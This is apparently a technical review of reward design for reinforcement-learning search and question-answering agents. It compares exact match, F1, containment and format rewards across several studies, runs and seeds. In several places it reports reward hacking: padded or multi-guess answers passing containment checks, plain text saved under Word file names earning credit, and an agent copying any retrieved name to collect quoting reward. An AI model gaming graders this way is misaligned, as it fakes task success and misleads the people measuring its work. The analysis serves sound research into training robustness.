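More runs would help to settle this. The team appears to have trained one model per reward, and Jayadas and colleagues call the comparison a "single-seed side ablation". Two runs with the same reward can end with very different scores if one goes wrong early, and we can't tell how often that happens from one run each. A gap of 20 points is too large to be sampling error in the test questions, but it could come from an unlucky training run.

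### The rewards also differed in scale

Exact match and containment gave −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a right one, while F1 gave a score between 0 and 1. The gap between the worst and best answers was therefore twice as large under the binary rewards as under F1.

Standardising rewards, as GRPO does, would cancel this difference in scale if the answer score were the whole reward. But the layout penalty was −2 in every case, equal to the gap between the scores for a right and a wrong answer under exact match and twice the gap under F1.

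The effect is easiest to see with the same binary answer score on both scales. Suppose 40% of the rollouts in a batch are right, 50% are wrong, and 10% are both wrong and badly laid out. Adding the layout penalty to the answer score gives these advantages:

| Rollout | Reward, 0/1 scale | Advantage | Reward, −1/+1 scale | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.92 | 1 | +1.09 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.23 | −1 | −0.47 |
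| Wrong and badly laid out | −2 | −2.52 | −3 | −2.03 |

The gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is about a third wider on the −1/+1 scale than on the 0/1 scale. On the 0/1 scale, more of the update goes toward correcting the output format, and the penalty for drifting from the original model is larger relative to the answer reward. The F1 run was therefore probably under more pressure to stay well-formed and close to the original model, which may have kept it stable for reasons unrelated to word overlap.

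The difference in scale may also have hurt F1. Hu and colleagues report that the basic version of Reinforce++ "performs best with symmetric rewards, such as -1/1". By that advice, the team gave exact match and containment the more suitable scale, and F1 still performed best. The results don't show which effect was larger.

Exact match and containment both paid −1 or +1, so reward scale cannot explain why containment beat exact match by 19.8 points. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons, and it favours leniency, though the doubt about single runs still applies. Comparing F1 with containment is much less clean, because F1 gives partial credit to wrong answers, penalises extra words and uses a different scale, and any of these could have helped or hurt. Paying +1 for answers above some F1 threshold and −1 for the rest would have removed the partial credit while keeping the penalty for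 extra words, but R1-Searcher does not report such a run.

### R1-Searcher++ returns to containment with a word limit

Two months later, the same group dropped F1 from the reward. *R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model to search only when it cannot answer from memory. The answer reward is 1 if the model's answer contains the reference answer and has at most ten words, and 0 otherwise.

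The paper gives two reasons for using containment: exact match was too strict, and the reward had to work with a new bonus for economical searching. The bonus goes to the correct rollout with the fewest searches in its group, and equals twice the variance in the number of searches, up to a maximum of 2. For example, if all four rollouts in a group are correct and use 1, 2, 2 and 3 searches, the variance is 0.5, so the rollout with one search gets a bonus of 1 and earns 2 in total. Awarding the bonus requires a yes-or-no judgment of whether each rollout is correct. Containment provides this directly, whereas F1 would need a cut-off, which would be hard to choose because a wrong date can score higher than a correct sentence.

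The word limit was a response to reward hacking. Song and colleagues observed that the policy could easily inflate its containment score by writing longer answers. The long answers in the March experiment are consistent with this.

A ten-word limit stops long padding but still allows several guesses. "Victoria became queen on 20 June 1837" has seven words and rightly passes, but the list "20 June 1837, 26 June 1830 or 28 June 1838" has ten and also passes. With two-word names, a policy could list five people and get the full reward if any of them was right. Song and colleagues do not report that their policy learned to do this, but the answer reward does not discourage it.

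On four multi-hop datasets, the judge marked an average of 55.2% of the new agent's answers correct, against 52.9% for R1-Searcher, presumably still trained with F1. The new agent also searched less, 1.61 times per question instead of 2.30. On the F1 metric it was slightly worse, at 53.7 against 54.5 when the four datasets count equally. (The averages printed in the paper, 45.3 and 45.6, do not match its own figures for the individual datasets.)

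R1-Searcher++ differed in more than its reward. It began with supervised training on 805 worked examples, and it had the search bonus and an extra training objective for memorising retrieved facts. Song and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus or the memorisation objective and tested it on Bamboogle and MuSiQue, which allows a closer comparison between containment with a word limit and F1.

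| | R1-Searcher | R1-Searcher++ without bonus or memorisation | Full R1-Searcher++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle, judged correct | 54.4 | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| Bamboogle, F1 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 60.8 |
| MuSiQue, judged correct | 31.4 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| MuSiQue, F1 | 35.7 | 32.2 | 33.8 |

The stripped-down version was level with R1-Searcher on judged correctness and about three points behind on F1. This is roughly the result to expect if training with either reward makes a policy equally good at finding answers, and training with the F1 reward also makes it better at matching the reference's wording. The supervised examples and the different prompt may have helped the containment-trained model, which could mask a small advantage for partial credit, but an advantage near 52.6% is very unlikely.

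## Search-R1++: word-overlap credit and the model that stopped answering

In R1-Searcher, F1 training beat exact-match training by a wide margin, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite in February 2026. They rebuilt Search-R1 with its original training questions and search engine, and changed only the reward. The F1-trained models scored lower than the exact-match ones and increasingly stopped giving answers during training. Small penalties for inaction fixed the problem, but Xu and colleagues didn't try the same penalties with exact match.

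### The experiment

The experiments used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B for 600 steps. PPO measures advantages against the predictions of a second network, the critic. Each question got one rollout, so there were no groups, and F1 could not help by reducing the number of groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward. The prompt told the policy to search and answer without writing out its reasoning first.

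The repaired reward, which they call F1+, is

F1 − 0.1 if the policy never searched − 0.1 if it gave no answer.

The scores below are averages over the seven question sets.

| Training reward | 7B, EM score | 7B, F1 score | 3B, EM score | 3B, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

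Exact-match training scored higher than F1 training even on the F1 metric, though by only 0.002 at 3B. F1 training did better on one dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where R1-Searcher's exact-match model did so badly. There, the F1-trained 7B model scored 0.392 on exact match, compared with 0.360 for the 7B model trained on exact match.

Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, but their other experiments give some idea of the noise. When they trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without a critic, F1+ beat exact match by 0.017 at 7B and 0.003 at 3B. With PPO, the leads were 0.007 and 0.024. (The paper prints an average of 0.437 for exact match with REINFORCE at 7B, but the seven scores behind it average 0.425.) F1+ scored higher in all four comparisons, but its larger lead was at 7B with REINFORCE and at 3B with PPO, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 probably mean little. Plain F1's deficit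 at 3B, 0.009, is about that small, but its deficit at 7B, 0.031, is harder to dismiss.

### Longer answers, then no answers

In the first 250 steps, while training was still stable, the policy trained with F1 gave longer answers than the one trained with exact match. The mean length was 2.85 against 2.42, and the 90th percentile was 4 against 3. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they counted words or tokens. The difference is consistent with the rewards, because F1 penalizes extra words less than exact match does.

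The paper attributes the lower final scores to this length bias. That seems doubtful, because F1+ gives the same partial credit to a padded answer, and the models trained with F1+ had the highest exact-match scores.

At both model sizes, the overall score of the run trained with the F1 reward sometimes dropped sharply. Each time, the policy also answered a smaller share of the questions, which Xu and colleagues call answer avoidance. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed roughly level.

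The steady accuracy is informative. If the policy had learned to keep quiet when it was likely to be wrong, the remaining answers would have been on easier questions and their accuracy should have risen. Level accuracy suggests that the policy fell silent on easy and hard questions alike. (It could also mean that the policy was getting worse at answering while it dropped the hardest questions, but the two effects would have had to cancel out.)

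### Does F1 reward silence?

Xu and colleagues argue that the policy stopped answering because a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero, so giving no answer let it avoid the effort of complex reasoning. Wrong answers can earn zero, but that doesn't explain why the policy stopped answering. A missing answer always earns zero under F1, so even a poor guess has a higher expected reward. A poor guess also has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

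A model also loses more reward by not answering under F1 than under exact match. On the test sets, the F1-trained 7B model averaged 0.47 on F1 and 0.39 on exact match, so it would have had more to lose under F1, the reward that led to the collapse. The argument does apply to questions the policy always gets completely wrong, because answering them earns no more than not answering. But there are more of these questions under exact match, which gives 0 to every near miss. If scoring 0 either way were enough to cause the collapse, exact match should have been more prone to it.

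Staying silent also saves the policy little effort in this set-up. If the policy neither searches nor answers, Jin and colleagues' system inserts a prompt to rethink and gives it another turn. A silent policy therefore uses up all its turns, whereas a careless guess would end the rollout at once.

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model could in principle favor not answering, because an answer adds tokens that can incur the penalty. Xu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 for this penalty with their other two algorithms. At that rate, an answer with an expected reward of 0.47 would have to add 470 units of drift before not answering became the better choice, which is implausible for a few words.

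Answer avoidance also appeared under exact match, when Xu and colleagues used Search-R1's original prompt, which requires written reasoning. Asked when the first Curious George book came out, the policy retrieved a passage that gave 1941, then wrote "1941" in one reasoning block after another without ever submitting it as an answer. The reference answer was 1939, so 1941 would have scored 0 anyway. Before that collapse, the number of reasoning blocks in a rollout had a correlation of 0.43 with its reward, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO wrongly credited the extra blocks for the reward, so the policy kept adding them.

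The F1 run used the prompt without written reasoning, so its model may have stopped answering for a different reason. None of the four rollouts printed in the paper comes from that run. The model may have kept searching until it ran out of turns, or it may have stopped using the format that marks an answer. These failures would need different fixes.

### What could push a policy into silence

When answering earns more than silence, silence can spread only if the training algorithm mistakenly makes answering less likely. An inaccurate critic can cause this. Suppose answering earns 0.47 on average but the critic predicts 0.60. The average advantage of answering is then −0.13, so the updates make it less likely. A silent rollout should correct the error, because its advantage against the same prediction is −0.60. But the critic learns to predict a reward of about 0 once a rollout contains a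 few invalid turns. One more invalid turn then has an advantage of about 0, so training hardly discourages it.

Other PPO runs have failed in ways that fit this account. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2025) examines a failed run of a 7-billion-parameter search agent. Around steps 250 to 300, the critic-based advantages became erratic and the share of valid actions collapsed. After step 250, the policy increasingly failed to follow the output format, which in a system like Search-R1 would count as giving no answer. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that a randomly initialised critic with no warm-up made the policy collapse immediately, and that changing the critic's starting bias to 0.1 prevented this.

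Policies can also fail to finish because they run out of space or steps. In *C3* (2026), an agent trained with PPO and rewards for intermediate steps fell from 69.0% to 11.2% on a simulated shopping task. Its last reasoning block grew until it used up the space for the response, so the later turns never happened. *CodeScout* (2026) is closer to the Search-R1++ case because it used an F1 reward, computed over the files, modules and functions that an agent identified in a code base. The 14-billion-parameter agent often ran out of steps without submitting anything, and its reward fell almost to zero. *CodeScout* fixed this by adding a reward of 1 for finishing on exactly the last permitted turn. It does not report a comparable run with an exact-match reward, so we can't tell whether F1 contributed to the failure.

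GRPO can collapse even without a graded reward. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models in the Search-R1 set-up, and each model's reward fell to zero within 300 steps. They trace this to wrong rollouts that begin with a good search. By step 140, about 60% of one 3B model's wrong rollouts began with a search that found the same passages as the search in a correct rollout. Because GRPO penalises the whole rollout, the good search becomes less likely too. They stopped the collapse without changing the reward by adding a term to the training objective that counteracts this loss of probability, and the 7B base model's average exact match rose from 0.350 to 0.480.

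These cases show that a policy can stop answering even when the reward favours answers, but they don't explain why F1 did worse than exact match here. The difference may have been chance. Both F1 runs collapsed, and neither of the exact-match runs with the same prompt and algorithm did. But if two of the four runs were going to collapse regardless of the reward, there was a one-in-six chance that they would be the two F1 runs. Jayadas and colleagues trained a 0.8-billion-parameter agent on F1 with GRPO and saw no such collapse.

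### When errors cost more than silence

A reward that penalizes wrong answers can make declining to answer the better choice. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. People propose such rules to discourage models from making things up. The table compares this rule, with λ = 1, to the rewards in Search-R1++, assuming the policy has searched.

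| Result on the Victoria question | Exact match | F1 | F1+ | Error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 June 1830 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1 |
| 24 May 1819 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

If the policy is right with probability *q*, answering earns *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average. This is positive only when *q* is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 82% for λ = 4.5. An ideal policy would answer when *q* is above this threshold and decline otherwise. Che and colleagues show that training can instead make the policy decline every question.

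In one of their simulations, the policy has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the others. With λ at 4.5, the expected reward for answering is +0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, so answering everything averages about −1.5 per question. The policy cannot adjust its probability of answering separately for each question, so the losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones.

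Once the model has almost stopped answering, little pulls it back. If *p* is the probability of answering, the pull of the reward and the pull towards the original model are both proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model's first token committed it to answering or refusing. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but started again after more than 6,000 steps.

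This mechanism cannot explain the collapse in Search-R1++, because it only operates when answering every question loses reward on average. F1 and exact match have no error penalty (λ = 0), so answering never loses reward. The training score also fell in Search-R1++, whereas with an error penalty the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, which makes the collapse look like progress.

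If a bad critic or a lost format makes answers rare, the pull back towards answering may still be weak, because the policy seldom receives the reward that could correct it. GRPO partly offsets this, because standardisation lets even slight partial credit strongly encourage a single answer in a group where the other rollouts give none. With an error penalty, GRPO discourages a single wrong answer just as strongly, whatever the value of λ. Che and colleagues show that, when answers are this rare, GRPO in effect replaces every λ with 1.

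Their own fix is to have the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and to decide only at deployment which answers to withhold. F1+ penalizes missing answers but adds no confidence report. It also treats any submitted text as an answer, so a model can avoid the penalty by writing "unknown", though this earns no more than a wrong guess.

### The comparison that is missing

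The penalties raised the F1-trained model's exact-match score by 0.038 at 7B and 0.033 at 3B. Xu and colleagues conclude that F1 can surpass exact match when the penalties are added. But they added them only to F1, so F1+ differs from plain exact match in both the base reward and the penalties. They also always used the two penalties together, so their results don't show whether the penalty for not answering would have been enough on its own.

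There is also some reason to penalise attempts that don't search. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a system in which the share of attempts with no search rose from 0.5% to 100% between steps 300 and 400. The share with a final answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%, while exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. A penalty for not answering would not have prevented this. However, penalties on actions can backfire. When *PiCA* combined F1 with a penalty for every search, the policy shortened its responses to reduce the penalty, and performance collapsed after step 100. F1+ avoids that incentive, but a policy can escape its search penalty by making a single useless search.

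The closest test of exact match with an incentive to answer is in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Search-R1. A wrong answer earned a reward of 0.2 for the 3B models and 0.4 for the 7B models if the rollout followed the required format. A rollout with no answer failed the format check and earned 0. With PPO, average exact match rose from 0.303 to 0.389 for the 3B base model and from 0.431 to 0.434 for the 7B base model, but fell from 0.385 to 0.370 for the instruction-tuned 7B model.

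This reward also encouraged well-formed searches, which may explain most of the gain at 3B. The biggest improvement at that size was on Bamboogle's two-hop questions, where the score rose from 0.088 to 0.323. Exact match was not run with the penalties, but the results still give a rough idea of how it might score. If the penalties added 0.003 to exact match at 7B, F1+ would lead by only 0.004. At 3B, exact match would move ahead if it gained more than 0.024, and the format reward added 0.086 at that size.

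## A 0.8-billion-parameter search agent: exact match comes last

R1-Searcher and Search-R1++ seem to have used one run for each reward and model. In September 2026, Jayadas and colleagues at Leiden University published a comparison with three runs per reward on a much smaller model. With equal numbers of training steps, exact match came last all three times. Much of the gap came from searches that never ended in an answer.

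### The experiment

In earlier work, reinforcement learning alone was too unstable to teach models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters to search, so a larger model had to guide them. Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B without such guidance. They used GRPO on only the MuSiQue training questions, with five rollouts per question, each limited to 10 turns and 8,192 tokens.

They compared three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor. The floor gives 0.1 instead of 0 to a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference. It is not added to other scores, so an answer with an F1 of 0.5 still earns 0.5.

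The training runs for each reward used the same three random seeds, which set the question order and rollout sampling. The computing budget limited the runs to 180, 230 or 312 steps, depending on the seed, and 312 steps is about one pass through the data. The fairest comparison therefore uses each run's best checkpoint from the first 180 steps. The scores below are exact match averaged over the seven test sets, which count equally and contain 51,713 questions in total. The untrained model scored 0.092.

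| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean at 180 steps | Mean at full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.294 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.315 |

The models trained on exact match also had the lowest average F1 (0.340, against 0.393 for models trained on F1 and 0.389 for those trained on F1 with the floor) and the lowest containment score (0.300, against 0.370 and 0.353). None of the models were trained on containment, so the containment ranking does not come from testing each model on its own reward.

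Six of the seven test sets were not used in training, so this is the most direct evidence so far on whether a reward's effect carries over to new kinds of questions. R1-Searcher had one unseen set out of three, and Search-R1++ had five out of seven but no repeated runs. The sets are not entirely independent, however, because the agent searched the same copy of Wikipedia to answer all of them.

F1's advantage carried over to only some of the new sets. At full length, exact-match and F1 training tied at 0.387 on the three mostly single-fact sets, none of which the models had trained on. On the four multi-hop sets, exact match averaged 0.224 and F1 averaged 0.266. About half of F1's overall lead came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and without it the lead shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.4.

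### How firm the ranking is

If the reward made no difference, exact match would have a one-in-three chance of coming last at each seed and a one-in-27 chance of coming last at all three (p = 0.037). This calculation is fair only if the team suspected in advance that exact match would lose. They designed the experiment to test exact match but did not register a prediction that it would lose, and their pilot on a 0.6-billion-parameter model had suggested that the floored reward would lose instead. They therefore give two more cautious p-values. The first is 0.074, which also counts the chance of exact match coming first at all three seeds. The second is 0.111, which counts the chance of any one of the three rewards coming last at all three seeds.

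Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint, from roughly 18 to 31 candidates, using the same test questions on which they report scores. This inflates every score and may inflate some runs more than others. F1 led exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points at the three seeds, and the team considers only the 6.9-point lead clearly larger than this effect.

That largest lead shrank with more training. At seed 44, the only one to run for 312 steps, the exact-match model rose from 0.249 to 0.318, overtaking the floored reward (0.309) and coming within 3.4 points of F1 (0.352). Models trained on exact match may learn more slowly. But the exact-match training reward rose fastest at first and then levelled off, and at seed 43 the test score peaked at step 120 and then slipped. Longer runs at the other two seeds would help settle this, as would runs with other models, since all nine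 runs used the same one.

### Groups without a right answer

Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact match produced too many zero-spread groups. Early in training, only 4.5% to 4.8% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. At that rate, the formula predicts that about 79% of groups of five would have zero spread. F1 could still have given different scores to some of the wrong answers in those groups.

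They have some indirect evidence. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the training signal, was lowest under exact match at every seed. At two of the three seeds, the exact-match policy also chose words almost as randomly at the end of training as at the start, while five of the six F1 runs became less random. Other differences between the runs could have caused both effects. For instance, rollouts stayed longer under exact match, and length can also affect the gradient.

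The team did not record how much the rewards varied within each group, which would have been the direct test. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends logging the share of groups in which every reward is the same from the start of training. In one of Verma's runs, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics with a 0/1 reward, the reward and the loss were both exactly zero on about 70% of the steps.

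The floored reward gives some reason to doubt that spread explains the whole ranking. At the start of training, 72% to 75% of rollouts gave no valid answer. Exact match and plain F1 both scored these 0, the same as a completely wrong answer, while the floored reward gave a well-formed wrong answer 0.1. The floor should therefore have created reward differences within many more groups than plain F1 did, but the policies trained on the two rewards finished only about 0.3 points apart on average. Perhaps the extra differences taught the policy to finish its answers without helping it find better ones.

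Larger groups would also test the explanation, as Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge. Some teams avoid the problem by not comparing rollouts within a group. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that run long searches, because every rollout on a hard question may fail. It scores individual stages and turns as well as the final answer, so the policy can still learn from a failed search.

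### Searches that never reached an answer

Jayadas and colleagues examined 67,569 test rollouts per reward on the four multi-hop sets. They counted a rollout as aborted, with a score of 0, if it reached the turn limit or gave no readable answer. For every reward, accuracy among completed rollouts was highest after two searches, and at that number of searches the models trained on exact match were the most accurate.

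| Training reward | Aborted rollouts | Exact match after two searches, completed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 22.8% | 0.386 |
| F1 | 12.7% | 0.378 |
| F1 with floor | 5.0% | 0.341 |

The aborted rollouts could account for all of F1 training's lead on these sets. With each question weighted equally, exact-match training scored about 0.247 at full length and F1 training about 0.275. If the exact-match models had aborted only as often as the F1 models, they would have caught up by getting about 27% of the additional answers right, and they got about 32% of their completed answers right. This estimate assumes that the abort counts and the full-length scores come from the same checkpoints. But the unfinished questions were probably harder than average, so the exact-match models may not have reached 27% on them.

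Many rollouts also went unfinished during training, mostly because they hit the 8,192-token limit. At the start, 62% to 68% of rollouts reached it. By the end, only about 1% did with either F1 reward, but with exact match 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% still did at the three seeds. At seed 44, F1 training reduced the average number of searches from 6.6 to 3.4, while exact match ended at 6.2, close to where it began.

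Jayadas and colleagues think the token limit acted as a hidden penalty on length. A wrong answer often gets partial credit under F1, but under exact match it scores 0, the same as running out of tokens, so the policy has less incentive to stop searching. In this experiment, exact match left more questions unanswered than F1 did, whereas Xu and colleagues saw answer avoidance with F1.

Shorter rollouts did not by themselves make the agent more accurate. In seven of the nine runs, checkpoints that searched more scored higher. The exact-match model at seed 44 recovered late, while more than a third of its training rollouts were still hitting the limit. It may have been learning to search better while failing to stop.

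Adding the 0.1 floor to exact match would have separated these explanations, because that reward gives credit for finishing but not for overlapping words. The team did not try it, but Jin and colleagues tested a similar format reward in their follow-up to Search-R1. With GRPO, it raised average exact match from 0.312 to 0.382 for the 3-billion-parameter base model and from 0.350 to 0.420 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Both gains are larger than F1's lead at 0.8 billion parameters. But the scores of the instruction-tuned versions fell, from 0.336 to 0.319 at 3 billion parameters and from 0.396 to 0.378 at 7 billion.

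It is unclear which result would apply to Qwen3.5-0.8B. Like the instruction-tuned models, it had further training after pretraining. But at first, nearly three-quarters of its rollouts ended without a valid answer, which suggests it had as much to learn about finishing as a base model.

Researchers have also changed how unfinished rollouts count. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) keeps the reward of a cut-off rollout in the group's average but leaves its tokens out of the update. This avoids discouraging good searches that ran out of space, but it also puts less direct pressure on the policy to finish. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) gives rollouts that the training system itself cuts short to save computation an estimate of how close they had come to the answer, instead of 0. The best version it compares halved this estimate early in training and used it in full later.

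### Paying for a well-formed answer

The 0.1 floor did teach the policy to answer more often. At seed 42, Jayadas and colleagues found that the share of valid answers was 98.2% with the floor and 89.3% with plain F1. Exact match was only 0.9 points higher with the floor, so most of the additional answers were probably wrong.

The floor also made the training reward a poor guide to progress. The table shows the highest values each run reached during training at seed 44.

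| Training reward | Highest reward | Highest exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| F1 with floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The floored reward rose highest because it also gave credit for well-formed wrong answers, but its exact-match rate was the lowest. The exact-match rates differ by only 1.4 points, so this is not evidence that the floor did much harm, but it does show that a higher reward doesn't always mean more right answers. Partial credit for overlapping words can mislead in the same way. Verma trained a search agent whose F1 reward stayed at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

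Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, a lone 0.1 among zeros counts for as much as a lone 1 for a right answer would. On questions the policy can't yet answer, the 0.1 floor may therefore strongly encourage any well-formed guess.

Format credit seems to have done more damage in a larger agent. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer difficult medical questions in Chinese, some of which take dozens of searches. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per question, and a language model judged the answers. In one version, the policy earned credit for good format whether or not the answer was right. The format score rose steadily, while the correctness score fluctuated without a clear trend. The policy had learned to force out an answer, even a wrong one, before it ran out of space.

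Lin and colleagues then made format credit depend on correctness. A right answer earned 1.0 if it followed the format and 0.8 if it did not, and a wrong answer earned 0 either way. The two scores now rose together. The only evidence is these training curves, because the paper does not give final test scores for the two rewards.

With the stricter reward, the agent also learned to finish more often, although finishing alone earned no reward. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the share of searches that ended within the limits rose from 58.0% to 63.5% in English and from 67.6% to 72.5% in Chinese. The 0.8-billion-parameter agent had trouble with exact match, but this model had already learned from worked examples of long searches, and the team had removed questions that were too easy or too hard. Its groups were therefore more likely to contain both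 right and wrong answers.

Differences in how much early guessing hurts accuracy may explain why the floor was fairly harmless in one experiment and format credit was not in the other. On the multi-hop sets, accuracy peaked at two searches, so an agent that stopped early often had what it needed. On the medical questions, an agent that stopped early could still be far from finishing its search. The size of the credit probably matters too. Jin and colleagues found that a small format reward had little effect, but one that was too large lowered the final score.

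A reward can also depend on the output having the correct format. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent that had to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. The grader read only the text, so the agent could earn partial credit for plain text saved under a Word file name. Without a check on the files, the training reward collapsed after step 40. Training became stable when invalid files received a reward of 0.

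### The knowledge-graph agent that lost its format

A strict condition works only if the policy meets it often enough to learn from. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from Freebase, a database that stores facts as links between things. The model could use only four commands, and a failed lookup returned an empty list with no explanation.

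Two GRPO runs that rewarded only the final answer ended with no valid outputs on 3,531 test questions. One run's reward was half exact match and half F1, so partial credit did not prevent the collapse. The other used exact match with Search-R1's training settings, according to the paper's appendix, but a table in the same paper lists the mixed reward for this run too.

After supervised training on worked examples, and before any reinforcement learning, the model's exact-match score was only 0.001, so it had little room to fall. If each rollout had that chance of being right, more than 99% of groups of eight would contain no exact match. The model kept some of its knowledge. After the run with Search-R1's settings, 36.45% of its outputs contained the reference answer, but none were in a valid format.

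F1 may even have helped preserve the bad format. The model trained with the mixed reward scored 0.119 on F1 although none of its outputs were valid, so the test scorer evidently gave some credit to malformed answers. If the training scorer did the same, the policy could earn reward without fixing its format.

Giving credit for valid commands and other intermediate steps restored the format, and exact match reached 32.5%. But the policy made only one lookup per question, always with a command that never returned an empty list, and then answered from memory. The answer was both correct and present in the lookup results in only one of the 3,531 cases.

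Another version of the reward gave credit when the answer quoted something the agent had retrieved. This worked for 250 steps, and the share of questions with a right answer found in the retrieved results rose from 3.8% to 9.6%. Within the next 50 steps, exact match fell from 39.5% to 0. The policy had apparently learned to make one lookup, copy any name from the result and stop. Only a quarter of the reward depended on the answer being right, and the total reward was highest after the collapse. The same pattern appeared with four seeds.

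Sun and Kazakov tried replacing the empty lists with helpful error messages, but the policy still collapsed. When they withheld the credit for quoting until the agent had made two different successful lookups, the policy did not collapse in any of the three runs they tried, which lasted 300 to 400 steps.

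## LoongRL: accepting an answer that contains the reference or is contained in it

Exact match came last in two of the comparisons so far, but it can beat F1 when training with GRPO. *LoongRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about long documents. Exact match beat F1 by 4.1 points and came second to two-way substring match, which gives 1 if the answer contains the reference or the reference contains the answer. Substring match's lead over exact match came entirely from two question sets that the model had not trained on, and the reason for the lead is unclear.

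### Questions hidden in long inputs

In LoongRL, the policy receives all the documents at once rather than searching for them. The input is about 16,000 tokens long, and most of the documents are irrelevant. The questions come from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Wang and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model try each of 277,000 questions eight times. They kept the 72,000 that it answered correctly at least once but not every time, and drew their training questions from those.

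Half of the multi-hop training examples, which the team calls KeyChain data, have the question hidden among the documents. The prompt gives a random 32-character identifier, which leads to a second identifier somewhere in the input, and so on until the chain reaches the question. Other chains lead to decoy questions. One hidden question is whom Matt Groening named the Simpsons character Milhouse after.

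The policy reasons first, then puts its final answer in a box. The program scores only the box, so mentioning the reference in the reasoning earns nothing. GRPO samples eight rollouts per question and scores each boxed answer by two-way matching, which gives 1 if the answer contains the reference or is contained in it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference for the Milhouse question is "President Richard Nixon". Two-way matching then gives 1 to "Richard Nixon", which exact match would reject, and also to "President".

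### The four rewards compared

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward. The table also includes the untrained model and a version trained with two-way matching on ordinary multi-hop questions instead of KeyChain data. Scores are percentages.

| Training reward | Average | NarrativeQA | QASPER | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 48.9 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 34.0 | 50.5 |
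| F1 | 65.1 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 79.5 | 58.0 | 86.4 |
| LLM judge | 66.9 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 87.6 |
| Exact match | 69.2 | 51.0 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 66.3 | 91.3 |
| Two-way match | 72.4 | 58.4 | 63.6 | 83.1 | 65.6 | 91.1 |
| Two-way match, no KeyChain data | 66.2 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 80.3 | 58.5 | 84.7 |

The paper and the *LoongRL* project page both print an average of 65.2 for the judge, but the five scores average 66.9, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong.

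Two-way matching beat exact match by 7.4 points on NarrativeQA, which has questions about books and film scripts, and by 8.7 on QASPER, which has questions about research papers. Neither set supplied training questions. On the three sets that did, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the difference ranged from −0.7 to +0.4, and two-way matching averaged 79.9 against 80.1 for exact match. Across all five sets, two-way matching led by 3.1 points (3.2 if calculated from the rounded averages).

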